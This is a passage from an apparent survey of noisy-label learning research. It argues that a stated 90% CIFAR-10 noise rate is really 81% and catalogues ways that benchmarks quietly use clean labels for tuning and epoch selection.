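The true noise rate on CIFAR-10 can't be the stated 90%. *HamBR* describes its noise as flipping labels to other classes, but at 90% such labels would carry no information, and 62.3% accuracy without clean labels would be impossible. Almost certainly, 90% of the labels were redrawn at random from all ten classes, including the correct one, which makes the true rate 81%. The correct label would then appear 19% of the time and each wrong one 9%, so the correct label is still about twice as common as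 any other. No result in the table comes from data where a wrong label is more common than the correct one.

### Clean labels hidden in the benchmarks

Many experiments described as using no clean data still use clean labels for decisions such as choosing settings. Chen and colleagues point out that in many earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, researchers tuned settings on the 10,000 clean test images. That is ten times the usual clean set of 1,000, so a method tuned this way may have used more clean labels than the clean-data methods it is compared with.

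Clean labels can enter in several other ways:

- **Choosing the epoch.** Some papers report the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. A practitioner without clean labels can't identify that epoch.
- **Choosing settings for each noise rate.** *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* averages accuracy over the last ten epochs, which avoids choosing the best one. But it sets one of its thresholds to 0.995 for 20% uniform noise and 0.925 for 80%, so a user would have to know the noise rate.
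- **Tuning on clean data first.** For artificial noise, Pickler and colleagues optimised their networks with clean training and validation labels, then adjusted the settings with noisy ones.
- **Reporting the best detection score.** Ghosh and Lan's method separated right labels from wrong ones better than the clean-data version did, but the scores are the highest reached during training. Finding that point requires knowing which labels are wrong.

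Rolnick and colleagues trained with four learning rates at each noise level and kept the one that performed best. They don't mention a noisy validation set, so they probably compared the learning rates on clean labels.

*Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) uses the same settings for every method because a clean validation set may be impractical to obtain. This seems fair, but *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) argues that results then depend heavily on which settings the researchers fixed. It instead gives every method the same search budget and chooses settings by accuracy on noisy validation labels.

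The effect of removing hidden clean labels depends on why they helped. Choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy on 10,000 test images adds little through chance alone. If 200 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best score would be about 1.1 points too high, even if their mistakes were independent.

Avoiding memorisation matters far more, and how much it helps varies between methods. In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026), L2B, a method that uses clean data and the network's own predictions, lost at most 0.4 points between its best and last epochs. Meta-Weight-Net lost 4 to 12 points in the comparison described earlier, and ordinary training on MNIST with 80% label noise lost 66. Reporting results from the best epoch therefore helps unstable methods most and can change which method appears best.

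Noisy validation labels or Label Wave can often replace the hidden clean labels for choosing an epoch (see the section on early stopping). Ma and colleagues therefore report accuracy at the epoch chosen using noisy validation labels, alongside the usual figures.

Choosing settings without clean labels is harder. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) compared methods that use extra information about the annotation process. Most of them did better when clean validation labels guided both early stopping and the choice of settings, though the paper's main conclusions stayed the same. Conclusions can also change, as in the example from Bernhardt and colleagues, where the worse of two classifiers scored higher on noisy labels.

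Li, Fan and colleagues come closer to an experiment without clean data. They chose the learning rate using a tenth of the training set, with its noisy labels, and used the true labels only to score the results. But their image networks, like LiLAW's, had been pretrained on ImageNet, where most labels are correct.
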